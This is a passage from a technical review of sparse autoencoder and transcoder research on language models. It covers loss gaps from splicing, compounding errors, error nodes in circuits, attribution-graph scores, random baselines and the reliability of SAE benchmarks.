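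Zeng and colleagues interpret the fine-tuning result as evidence that the improvement depends on training with activations chosen for their relevance to the prediction. The experiment can't show this by itself, because KL fine-tuning pulls the predictions back toward the original model's regardless of why they differed, and the loss gap would be zero if the predictions matched exactly. In a separate, more informative control, ordinary TopK SAEs at each of the model's 16 layers had gaps of 0.07 to 0.39 nats, and using the same selection rule to choose among SAEs from the candidate layers gave a gap of 0.08. Selecting a layer without also training on the selected activations therefore isn't enough to produce the improvement.

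### How much of the gap remains

None of the remedies that aim to preserve the original model's predictions closes the gap.

| Remedy | Models tested | What remains of the loss gap |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters around a frozen SAE | Gemma 2, 2B to 27B | 45% to 70%, or 0.01 to 0.17 nats |
| Short KL fine-tune | Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M | 50% to 80% |
| PC1 bypass | Nine models | 56% to 99%, or 0.065 to 0.213 nats |
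| Gradient-weighted selection | GPT-2 | Slightly less than with TopK |
| KL fine-tuning of ScopeSAE | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.07 nats |

Yin and colleagues measured a gap of 0.094 nats for SAEBench's TopK SAE for Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents and 80 active. Reducing that gap by 20% would leave 0.075 nats, which raises perplexity by 8%, and reducing it by 50% would leave 0.047 nats, which raises perplexity by 5%. Under the illustrative scaling law used earlier, with an original loss of 2.5 nats, these reductions would raise the equivalent training compute from 48% of the original to 55% and 68%, respectively.

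Combining fine-tuning with adapters is unlikely to shrink the loss gap much more than either does alone, because their gains overlap. Allowing 320 active latents instead of 80 reduces the same gap by about two-thirds, to 0.031 nats, but makes each code four times as long.

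## Splicing several layers at once and error terms in circuits

In circuit analysis, researchers try to explain a prediction as a chain of steps, in which latents at one layer produce latents at later layers and eventually the next token. This requires SAEs at many layers at once. A single splice into a small model typically raises the loss by 0.1 to 0.25 nats, but several splices can raise it by far more than the sum of their separate loss gaps. Most circuit researchers avoid this increase by adding each SAE's reconstruction error back into the model, which restores the output exactly but leaves part of the computation unexplained.

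### How errors compound

Suppose a researcher splices one SAE into layer 10 and another into layer 20. The first splice changes the residual stream, and the layers in between compute on the changed stream. The second SAE then receives $x + \delta$ in place of the true activation $x$. The difference between its output and the true activation has two parts:

$$\text{SAE}(x + \delta) - x = \underbrace{\left[\text{SAE}(x) - x\right]}_{\text{its own error}} + \underbrace{\left[\text{SAE}(x + \delta) - \text{SAE}(x)\right]}_{\text{inherited error}} .$$

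A test at one layer measures only the effect of that SAE's own error. When SAEs are spliced in at several layers, the later ones also inherit error from the earlier ones. This inherited error could in principle be small, because an SAE removes any disturbance that its latents don't respond to. But each SAE was trained only on activations from the intact model, so its training data didn't include the errors of earlier SAEs.

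Thresholds can make an inherited error larger. Suppose a JumpReLU latent has a threshold of 1 and a pre-activation of 1.1. If $\delta$ lowers the pre-activation by 0.2, the latent switches off and its coefficient falls from 1.1 to 0. In a TopK SAE, a small disturbance can replace one active latent with another. If the language model's own layers suppress small disturbances but respond sharply to larger ones, as the plateau experiments on GPT-2 suggest, several errors that are harmless separately could do serious damage together.

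### Several SAEs in Llama 3.1 8B

Chen and colleagues spliced sets of up to 15 Llama Scope SAEs into Llama 3.1 8B. Each SAE had 131,072 latents, with 50 active per token. They spaced the layers in each set as widely as possible, so the larger sets don't simply add layers to the smaller ones.

| Number of SAEs | Layers | Loss (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10, 20, 30 | 3.55 | 35 |
| 5 | 6, 12, 18, 24, 30 | Almost 10 | About 20,000 |
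| 7 | 4, 8, 12, 16, 20, 24, 28 | 7.83 | 2,500 |

With five SAEs, the model did worse than a unigram model, which predicts each token from its overall frequency alone. Seven SAEs did less damage than five, so the damage doesn't depend only on the number of SAEs. The two sets share only layers 12 and 24. The SAE at layer 6 or 18 may be unusually harmful, or the errors from the five SAEs may combine badly. We can't tell which explanation is right from the losses for whole sets.

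Chen and colleagues then trained low-rank adapters on the model with all the SAEs in place. The loss fell from 3.55 to 2.45 nats with three SAEs and from 7.83 to 2.78 with seven. With adapters, the loss with three SAEs was lower than the loss with a single SAE and no adapters. The intact model's loss is presumably below 2.45 nats, so without adapters the seven SAEs raised it by more than 5 nats, whereas seven separate gaps of 0.25 nats would add up to only 1.75.

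After adapter training, the model with seven SAEs had a perplexity of 16, so seven sparse codes in a row can carry most of the information needed for prediction. Much of the original damage must have come from how the layers and SAEs responded to one another's errors. However, the adapters in front of the SAEs may also have made the model's activations easier to reconstruct, so a circuit found this way would need checking in the original model.

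### Error nodes

The more common approach does not change the model's weights and keeps the reconstruction error as a separate term. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) write each activation as $x = \hat{x} + e$ and treat both the latents and the error as parts of the model's computation. In a circuit diagram, an error node represents the error at one layer and token.

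If $M$ stands for the layers after the splice, the output is

$$M(\hat{x} + e) = M\big(\hat{x} + (x - \hat{x})\big) = M(x) .$$

Adding the error term to an SAE's reconstruction restores the original activation for any SAE. If an SAE always returned zero, the error term would equal the whole activation, and the model's output would still be exact. An exact output is therefore no evidence that the latents explain anything. Adding the error back does stop errors from compounding across layers, because every SAE receives the true activation.

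To find out which nodes matter, Marks and colleagues compare two texts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They measure the model's preference for one verb form with a number $m$, here the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The indirect effect of a node $a$ is the change in $m$ when the node takes its value from the second text while the model processes the first:

$$\text{IE}(a) = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a = a_{\text{patch}}) - m(x_{\text{clean}}) .$$

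Measuring each node's effect on the model's answer in a separate run would take too long, so researchers estimate the effects from gradients. The nodes with the largest estimated effects form the circuit. Error nodes, which represent the part of an activation that the autoencoder doesn't reconstruct, are selected the same way, so the circuit also shows where that part influences the answer.

### Removing the error nodes

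Marks and colleagues tested this on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70m, with SAEs on the residual stream and on the attention and MLP outputs. These SAEs left 1% to 15% of the variance unexplained. To score a circuit $C$, they replaced every node outside it with its average value and calculated

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{model}) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $\varnothing$ is an empty circuit, with every node at its average. The score is 1 if the circuit alone gives the model's full preference for the correct verb.

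SAE circuits with fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, whereas circuits built from neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to explain half. The comparison favours the SAE circuits because an error node counts as one node but can carry an entire vector. Marks and colleagues therefore also scored circuits without error nodes. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited the performance that even large circuits could reach. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did less harm, and splicing at those sites also does less harm than splicing in the residual stream.

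The latents were still necessary, since ablating a few nodes from a circuit eliminated the model's performance on the task even with every error node left in place. So a small part of the variance can be necessary for the answer but not sufficient to produce it. Circuits small enough to label by hand also leave out a lot. The 86-node circuit for agreement across a relative clause had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

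### What the error nodes carry

Researchers later repeated the relative-clause analysis on Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope SAEs. In a typical prompt, "The girls that the assistants hate", the next verb must agree with "girls".

The average faithfulness was misleading. When the model barely prefers either verb, the denominator is close to zero and the score can take extreme values. Keeping only the third of prompts where the model had a clear preference lowered the faithfulness of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of these prompts and failed almost completely on the others.

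They then set the residual stream's error nodes at the last token to their average values, except in the last two layers, and faithfulness fell to 0.13. Restoring the original values of about 25 important latents per layer around layers 18 and 19 raised it to between 0.75 and 0.85. One important route from the errors to the verb seems to run through latents that later SAEs capture. Other routes may also exist, but restoring these latents could supply enough of the answer to hide them.

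The researchers proposed that the earlier errors contain intermediate steps of features that the model builds over several layers. An SAE trained on one layer might not detect such a feature until it is complete. More simply, the earlier SAEs may have missed some ordinary features.

One reader suggested that the nonlinear error, the part that a linear map can't predict from the activation, might only keep activations within their normal range. Without it, later layers would receive unfamiliar input and fail to compute the latents, even if the error carried no information about the sentence. But replacing the error nodes with those from a sentence whose subject has the opposite number pushes the model towards the other verb. Since the substituted errors come from a similar sentence, this result suggests that error nodes carry information about the subject, though they could also help to keep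 activations normal. Repeating the restoration experiment separately for the linear and nonlinear errors would help to show how much each role matters.

In a related experiment, researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a vector. At first, probes on the SAE's error were more accurate than probes on the full activation. That advantage disappeared with regularised logistic regression, which worked best on the full activation. The error contains information that a probe can read, but the experiment gives no reason to think this information is easier to read from the error than from the full activation.

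### Replacement models

Anthropic's researchers build circuits from transcoders instead of SAEs. An SAE trained on an MLP's output can show what the MLP added to the residual stream, but not how the MLP computed it from its input. A transcoder predicts the MLP's output from its input and can replace it.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder. Its latents at each layer read from the residual stream there and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $a^{k}$ holds the active latents at layer $k$, the reconstructed MLP output at layer $l$ is

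$$\hat{y}^{\,l} = \sum_{k=1}^{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{\,k \to l}\, a^{k} .$$

Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

Replacing every MLP output with these reconstructions gives a replacement model. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer language model had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. *Circuit Tracing* describes the remaining difference as significant and notes that errors can compound across layers. As with spliced SAEs, the transcoder's errors at earlier layers change the inputs it receives at later ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still reports a match rate of about 50%.

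The match depends heavily on the prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which left out the easy cases. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but on prompts from the memory tasks it studies. Compounding errors are also a concern outside language models. *DifFRACT* (2026) tests an image generator with all 32 of its MLPs replaced and no error terms, because small errors could build up over 16 layers and four rounds of image refinement.

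To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues switch to a local replacement model. They add an error node for each MLP output. They also freeze the intact model's values for the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, and for the factors that normalise the length of each layer's input. The output then matches the original model's exactly, for the same reason as with an SAE and its error node.

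Freezing these values makes the effect of one latent on another's pre-activation linear. Ameisen and colleagues can therefore draw an attribution graph, whose edges show how much each token embedding, latent and error node contributes to later latents and to the output. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so researchers can't trace a computation back past one. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled text, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

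Freezing attention leaves another gap, because the graph shows what information attention moved but not why. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options, but it didn't show how the model identified 1945, the year beside that letter, as correct.

### Replacement and completeness scores

Marks and colleagues had noticed that circuits from better SAEs attributed less of the effect to error nodes, and suggested using this share to measure an SAE's quality. Ameisen and colleagues measure something similar with two scores. They take the absolute value of every edge in the attribution graph and rescale the edges so that each node's inputs add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. If the matrix $A$ holds the rescaled edges, the total strength of all paths between each pair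 of nodes is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I .$$

Every path to the output starts at either a token embedding or an error node. The replacement score is the share of path strength that starts at token embeddings. The completeness score is the share of a node's direct inputs that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged over all nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output.

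Suppose every node gets 10% of its input from an error node. The completeness score is then 0.9 regardless of path length. But the replacement score is $0.9^3 = 0.73$ if every path from a token to the output has three edges, and $0.9^7 = 0.48$ if every path has seven.

Ameisen and colleagues compared their cross-layer transcoder with per-layer transcoders, which reconstruct each MLP separately, using 10 million latents in both cases.

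| Transcoder | Average path length | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 2.3 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 3.7 | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Raising each completeness score to the power of its path length gives $0.80^{2.3} = 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} = 0.40$, close to the actual replacement scores. This rough calculation suggests that the cross-layer transcoder scores higher mainly because its paths are shorter, since error nodes supply nearly the same share of each node's input in both graphs. Shi and colleagues also suggest that shorter paths may explain the difference.

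Shorter paths are easier to read, but the original model may not compute its answer in so few steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer graph replaced them with latents at layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model builds up this information step by step, the cross-layer graph does not show those steps.

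Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found preliminary evidence for this concern in cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a latent contributed to other layers, the less it resembled any neuron in the original MLP, and the correlations between these two measures were between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as a sign that the cross-layer connections don't follow the model's own computation. But a feature that the model really does spread over several layers may not resemble a single neuron either.

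Neither score measures prediction loss, so a replacement score of 0.61 doesn't mean the model would keep 61% of its performance without the error nodes. Both scores also use absolute values, so two error contributions that cancel count as much as two that reinforce each other.

### When the activations change

The local replacement model matches the original model exactly only on the prompt it was built for, so Ameisen and colleagues also changed activations in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers, and larger transcoders did slightly worse.

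Errors can compound here even though the match is exact on the unchanged prompt. Each error node keeps its value from the original prompt, but in the original model the part it represents can change with everything else. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation factors also contribute, particularly to errors in the size of the effects.

The graphs still predicted many effects reasonably well. The influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first latent in the original model. *Circuit Tracing* therefore treats attribution graphs as a source of hypotheses to test in the original model.

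### Newer transcoders

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, tried to reduce the error by letting the number of active latents in a transcoder vary by layer. An ordinary TopK transcoder for the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base keeps 10 latents at each layer, while theirs keeps the 360 highest-scoring latents across all layers. It assigned 12 to 14 to most of the middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct, and fewer than one on average to the last layer.

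They compared four transcoders, each with 32,768 latents per layer, by scoring their graphs on the same 100 prompts. The batch version in the table selects latents across many tokens during training and uses fixed thresholds afterwards.

| Transcoder | Active latents per token | FVU | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK, 10 per layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
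| TopK across layers and a batch | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| TopK across layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

In the best version, 38% of path strength still comes from error nodes, about the same as in Anthropic's transcoder for the 18-layer model. The models and prompts differ, so the similar scores aren't evidence that the method has stopped improving. FVU doesn't predict the ranking here, since the JumpReLU transcoder has the worst FVU but the second-highest replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute its score to its larger number of active latents, which gives influence more paths that avoid error nodes.

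The replacement score can also rank methods differently from a direct test of the model's predictions. On Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and passed the result through a trained linear map. This replacement model had a lower KL divergence from the original than one built from transcoders, although its FVU was much higher. But attribution graphs built from neurons had lower replacement scores than graphs from Gemma Scope transcoders when 10 to 100 units were active. The lower KL divergence may come partly from the linear map, which they trained to reduce KL divergence as well as FVU. Without the map, the pruned neurons had a high KL divergence and an FVU above 1, which is worse than always returning the mean.

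## Which fidelity measure should decide?

Measures of fidelity often favour different SAEs, so researchers disagree about which measure to use. KL divergence is probably the best general measure of how well a splice preserves the model's predictions. But a low KL divergence doesn't show that the SAE has found the model's features, or that the model can still do a particular task.

### KL divergence or cross-entropy

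Gurnee preferred the KL divergence because cross-entropy depends only on the probability given to the correct next token. If the original and spliced models give that token the same probability but differ on every other token, the loss gap is zero and the reconstruction looks perfect.

For example, after "The capital of Australia is", the original model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.4, "Sydney" 0.5 and "Melbourne" 0.1. If the splice swaps the probabilities of Sydney and Melbourne, the loss on the correct answer stays the same, but the KL divergence is

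$$0.5 \ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.1} + 0.1 \ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.64 \text{ nats}.$$

ScopeSAE is a real case of such a conflict, with a negative loss gap but a large KL divergence.

One reader of Gurnee's post doubted that SAEs need to be this faithful. If a splice makes the correct token much less likely, the SAE has probably lost something worth explaining, but a change among the other tokens might just be noise. For example, if the original model rates "big" slightly more likely than "large" and the spliced model reverses the order, an explanation of the model may not need to account for that difference. The reader was torn, though, because researchers might also want to explain why a model is confidently wrong, as with Sydney.

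The KL divergence already gives little weight to unlikely tokens. If a splice halves the probability of a group of tokens that together had 1%, and the other tokens gain in proportion, the KL divergence is only about 0.002 nats. The objection is still partly right, because the KL divergence doesn't distinguish meaningful changes among likely tokens from arbitrary ones. But cross-entropy gives a splice a better score for correcting the model's mistakes, which is a worse fault if the aim is to explain the model rather than to predict text. Both measures can be computed from the same two runs, so researchers can easily report both.

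### Does a useful dictionary need a small gap?

Another reader questioned whether the gap should go to zero. In toy data with known features, SAEs can find nearly all the true directions and still reconstruct the activations imperfectly, especially if the data contain noise. Researchers could then use the directions without replacing the model's activations with the reconstructions.

This can happen because finding the directions is easier than working out which of them are present. Suppose activations have 100 dimensions and are sums of 20 features of size 1, drawn from 3,200 random directions. If an encoder has every direction exactly right and projects the activation onto each one, its readings still include interference from the other features, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{20/100} \approx 0.45$. By chance, about 40 of the 3,180 absent features would have readings above 1,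 twice the number of features present, so the encoder would often select the wrong entries even with a perfect dictionary.

Whether this excuses a loss gap depends on what the SAE is for. Researchers need only a latent's direction to steer a model along it, but they can't claim that the latents account for a computation unless the latents carry the information that later layers use. The error nodes in the subject–verb circuits carried some of that information, so the latents alone didn't fully explain the computation.

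The excuse is also hard to check in a real model, where nobody knows the true directions. The best evidence is that Engels and colleagues reduced the error only slightly when they replaced an SAE's encoder with a slower search, so poor encoding doesn't seem to be the main source of error there.

### Good reconstruction without the true features

A small reconstruction error doesn't show that an SAE has found the true features either. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on artificial activations with 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. The SAEs also had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8.

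The tests covered JumpReLU, TopK and two variants of TopK (BatchTopK and Matryoshka). BatchTopK selects the largest pre-activations across a batch, so the number of active latents can vary between tokens. Matryoshka SAEs train nested groups of latents, and each group has to reconstruct the activation on its own.

| Frequency of the features | Type of SAE | Variance explained | True features recovered |
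|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | BatchTopK | About 67% | 0.1% |
| Widely varying | JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka | About 71% | 7% to 9% |
| Widely varying | TopK | About 71% | 43% |

When feature frequencies varied widely, TopK recovered about five times as many features as the other types, although all four explained the same share of the variance. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them.

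The percentages for varying frequencies make the failure look worse than it is, because they count rare and common features equally and the SAEs recovered almost only the most common ones. In this experiment, the most common 7% to 9% of features account for about 50% to 60% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. But frequency doesn't explain BatchTopK's failure in the equal-frequency test, where it recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features.

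The artificial data may also be harder than real activations in one respect, because it had more active features relative to its dimensions. It had 20 active features in 100 dimensions, whereas a typical SAE in the paper's language-model experiments had 160 active latents in 2,304 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues argue that real data should be harder overall, because real features are correlated and the artificial ones were independent.

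### Random baselines on a real model

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with baselines that keep part of the SAE at or near its random starting values:

- With a frozen decoder, the latents' directions stay random and only the encoder learns to use them.
- With a frozen encoder, the weights that determine what each latent responds to stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.
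- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can change but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

Fully trained SAEs should have done far better than these baselines if the usual tests measured whether an SAE had learned meaningful features. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Sparse probing measures how accurately a classifier can detect a concept from one or a few latents, and causal editing is the RAVEL score.

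| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing, 1 latent | Sparse probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

When spliced into the model, soft-frozen SAEs gave about the same cross-entropy and KL divergence as fully trained ReLU SAEs, and sometimes did better. SAEs with a fully frozen encoder or decoder did modestly worse than trained ones. The soft-frozen SAE's latents were also almost as easy to interpret as the trained SAE's, scoring 0.88 on an automated test compared with 0.90.

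The near-match on loss is weaker evidence than it seems because ReLU SAEs leave larger gaps than newer types do. No single baseline came close on every test. The frozen decoder came closest on sparse probing, and the soft-frozen decoder came closest on causal editing.

The soft-frozen decoder is also far from random. A decoder direction can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting value and still reach 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting value, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. So soft-frozen latents can align substantially with the model's features, although they can't match them exactly.

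Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 gives the directions less room to move from their random starting values and reduces the possible gain from 0.6 to 0.31. The variance explained fell from 79% to 69%, but sparse probing with one latent fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68. The probing and editing scores therefore depend only weakly on how far the directions can move.

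Simple geometry can predict how well truly random directions reconstruct an activation. Suppose the encoder reads an activation along $M$ random directions, keeps the $k$ largest readings, and rescales the resulting reconstruction as well as possible. In $d$ dimensions, the share of the squared length it reconstructs is about

$$\frac{A}{A + d},$$

where $A$ is the sum of the squares of the $k$ largest of $M$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For the SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, $A$ is about 1,600, which gives 41%. Korznikov and colleagues measured 43% at layer 12 and 40% at layer 19 with uniformly random directions. (The frozen decoder in the table did better because its random directions followed the covariance of real activations.) For Llama 3 8B the formula gives 30%, and they measured 27%.

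This calculation uses no information about the language model, so an SAE of this size gets roughly the first 40% of variance explained just from having many directions to choose from. The fully trained SAE explains 85%, well above that, so it has learned something about the activations. But it could have learned directions that are useful for reconstruction without matching the model's features.

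Some tests do separate trained SAEs from random ones. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, compare SAEs with dictionaries built from known concepts on the task of completing a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom left, Tom gave the keys to" with the right name. One test is whether changing a few latents has the same effect on GPT-2 small's answer as swapping in the activation from a different prompt. Shi and colleagues report that an SAE with a frozen random decoder did much worse on this test than trained SAEs.

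### Does average fidelity protect particular tasks?

The same kind of name-completion task shows that an SAE can improve on average while getting worse at something specific. In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) trained SAEs to preserve whatever a linear classifier or regression could predict from the activations.

If the rows of a matrix $X$ are $n$ activations, and $y$ lists a value to predict for each, the best regularised linear readout has the weights

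$$w_X = \arg\min_w \left( \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i^\top w - y_i)^2 + \lambda\,\lVert w \rVert^2 \right),$$

where $x_i$ is row $i$ of $X$ and $\lambda$ controls the regularisation. Its predictions are $X w_X$. Deshpande fits a second readout to the reconstructions $\hat{X}$, using the same random targets $y$, and adds a penalty to the squared error for differences between $X w_X$ and $\hat{X} w_{\hat{X}}$.

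The penalty makes high-variance directions less dominant. In a simplified version of the problem, omitting a direction whose squared values sum to $s$ adds $s$ to the squared error but $\left(s/(s + n\lambda)\right)^2$ to the new penalty. If $n\lambda = 1$, omitting a direction with $s = 100$ adds 100 times as much squared error as omitting one with $s = 1$, but only about 4 times as much penalty.

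Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs at one layer of GPT-2 small. The two SAEs in each pair had the same starting values and training text, but only one was trained with the penalty.

| Measure | Change with the penalty, across the three pairs |
|---|---|
| Difference in what linear readouts predict | 10.6% to 11.4% lower |
| Squared error | 0.1% to 0.3% lower |
| KL divergence on web text | 1.0% to 2.6% lower |
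| Accuracy on name completion | 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower |

The new SAEs were slightly better on every general measure in the table, but with them the model completed fewer names correctly in all three pairs. An average over ordinary text can easily hide such a loss. If the average KL divergence is 0.1 nats, a 2% improvement lowers it by 0.002 nats. An increase of 1 nat on one token in a thousand would cancel only half of that improvement.

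These are small differences at one layer of a small model, and three pairs are too few to show how often the conflict occurs. The subject–verb tests on end-to-end SAEs were also inconclusive. But one counterexample is enough to show that a lower average KL divergence doesn't guarantee better performance on every task.

The argument for averages is that nobody can test every task, and a score on one task is weak evidence about performance on the others. An average at least covers everything in the text in proportion to how often it occurs, so it is a sensible way to choose SAEs for general release. Someone using an SAE to study how a model completes names should also check that the spliced model can still complete them.

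### What a certificate guarantees

Average measurements also have sampling error, since they come from a limited amount of text. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, derive a bound that allows for this. They first run the SAE on separate text and record every latent that becomes active. The spliced model may then use only these latents, which they call the feature pool. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, the original model's average loss on all text from the same source is at most

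$$\hat{R}_{\text{SAE}} + \hat{\epsilon} + \Delta\,\hat{\eta} + \text{sampling margin}.$$

Here $\hat{R}_{\text{SAE}}$ is the measured loss of the spliced model with the restricted pool, and $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the average absolute difference in loss between the original model and the unrestricted spliced model. The term $\hat{\eta}$ is the fraction of test texts that need a latent outside the pool, and $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference between two losses.

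The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The test texts are independent samples from the source. The experiments used 32-token passages of web text.
- The loss has a known range. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal ensure this by averaging each prediction with a uniform guess, so no token's probability can be close to zero.
- The model, the SAE and the feature pool stay fixed before anyone looks at the test texts.

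They call the certificate informative if the bound is below the loss of uniform guessing. At layer 30 of Llama 3 8B, with 10,000 test passages, the spliced loss was 6.21 bits and the difference from the original was 0.92 bits. Missing latents added 0.05 bits and the sampling margin added 0.75. The resulting bound of 7.92 bits is far below the 16.97 bits of uniform guessing.

However, this is a weak requirement. The certificate bounds the original model's loss, which researchers can measure directly and bound more tightly, at 5.50 bits in this case. It is therefore useful only as an indirect test of whether the splice preserves enough predictive information, and an SAE can pass that test while doing severe damage. At layer 20 of the same model, the certificate was still informative with enough test passages, even though the splice raised the loss by 3.45 bits (2.4 nats) and the original and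 spliced models agreed on the most likely token only 36% of the time.

At layers 4 to 16, the measured losses were so high that no amount of text could have made the certificate informative. This may be due more to how the test was run than to early layers in general. At layer 4, the splice raised the loss by more than 10 bits, far more than in most published tests. The experiments kept only the 64 largest latents at each token, regardless of the rule used to train the SAE, which may have made the reconstructions worse. In GPT-2 small, the results hardly depended on the layer.

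Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal say that the certificate doesn't cover whether latents are interpretable or play a causal role. For most purposes, the loss gap, reported with a margin for sampling error, is more informative than the certificate because it directly measures the damage.

### Scores on practical tests

Another option is to judge SAEs by how well they work for their intended uses. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 200 SAEs on eight measures, including reconstruction, interpretability and several practical tests. It found that better scores on the usual measures of reconstruction and sparsity did not reliably mean better practical performance.

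Matryoshka SAEs are the clearest example. Shi and colleagues report that they led on five of the eight measures among SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 between 40 and 200, even though their reconstructions were only average for their sparsity. Increasing the width from 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction for every type of SAE but worsened feature absorption for every type except Matryoshka. Absorption occurs when a latent for a general concept stays inactive in some cases where it applies because a more specific latent is active instead. For example, a latent for words beginning with "s" might stay inactive on "snake" because a latent for snakes is active.

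These results are only as reliable as the tests that produced them. Chanin (2026) audited six of these tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and recommended abandoning two.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on misleading data, such as biographies in which every doctor is a man. The test switches off the latents most closely linked to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains a separate classifier for each category, such as each profession. It switches off the latents that matter most to one classifier and measures how much more that classifier's accuracy falls than the others' does.

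Chanin first ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. The last column gives the smallest difference between two single runs that is probably not due to noise.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
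| SCR, 10 latents switched off | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents switched off | 0.094 | 0.083 |

With 50 latents switched off, TPP scores are so noisy that one SAE would need to score nearly twice as high as another for a single comparison to mean much. Repeating the tests would reduce this noise, but SCR and TPP also had problems that repetition can't fix.

With 500 latents switched off, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer. With the standard 10 latents, SCR also fell during training for two of four SAEs.

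Chanin then trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations from *SynthSAEBench*, which he created with Adrià Garriga-Alonso. The benchmark has 16,384 known features, some of which can be active only when a more general feature is. He also added an ideal SAE with the exact directions and values of the 4,096 most common features. At the standard setting, the ideal SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of the trained ones. With 500 latents switched off, SCR scores had a rank correlation of −0.64 with how closely the SAEs' directions matched the true features. For TPP at its standard setting, the correlation was about zero.

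Sparse probing did much better, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 when the features were wholly or partly within the SAE's range. But its scores levelled off too early to distinguish between good SAEs. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, even though their average cosine similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin couldn't test RAVEL or automated interpretability this way because both need real text.

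The audit weakens any conclusion that rests on SCR or TPP, including the SCR changes that Karvonen found after KL fine-tuning. It doesn't affect the results on absorption, which Chanin didn't test. The larger version of sparse probing, with 113 datasets instead of 5, was the most reliable of the practical tests.

Even the better tests were poor at separating similar SAEs. When Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs with three random seeds each, only 7 of 34 scores clearly distinguished the four versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

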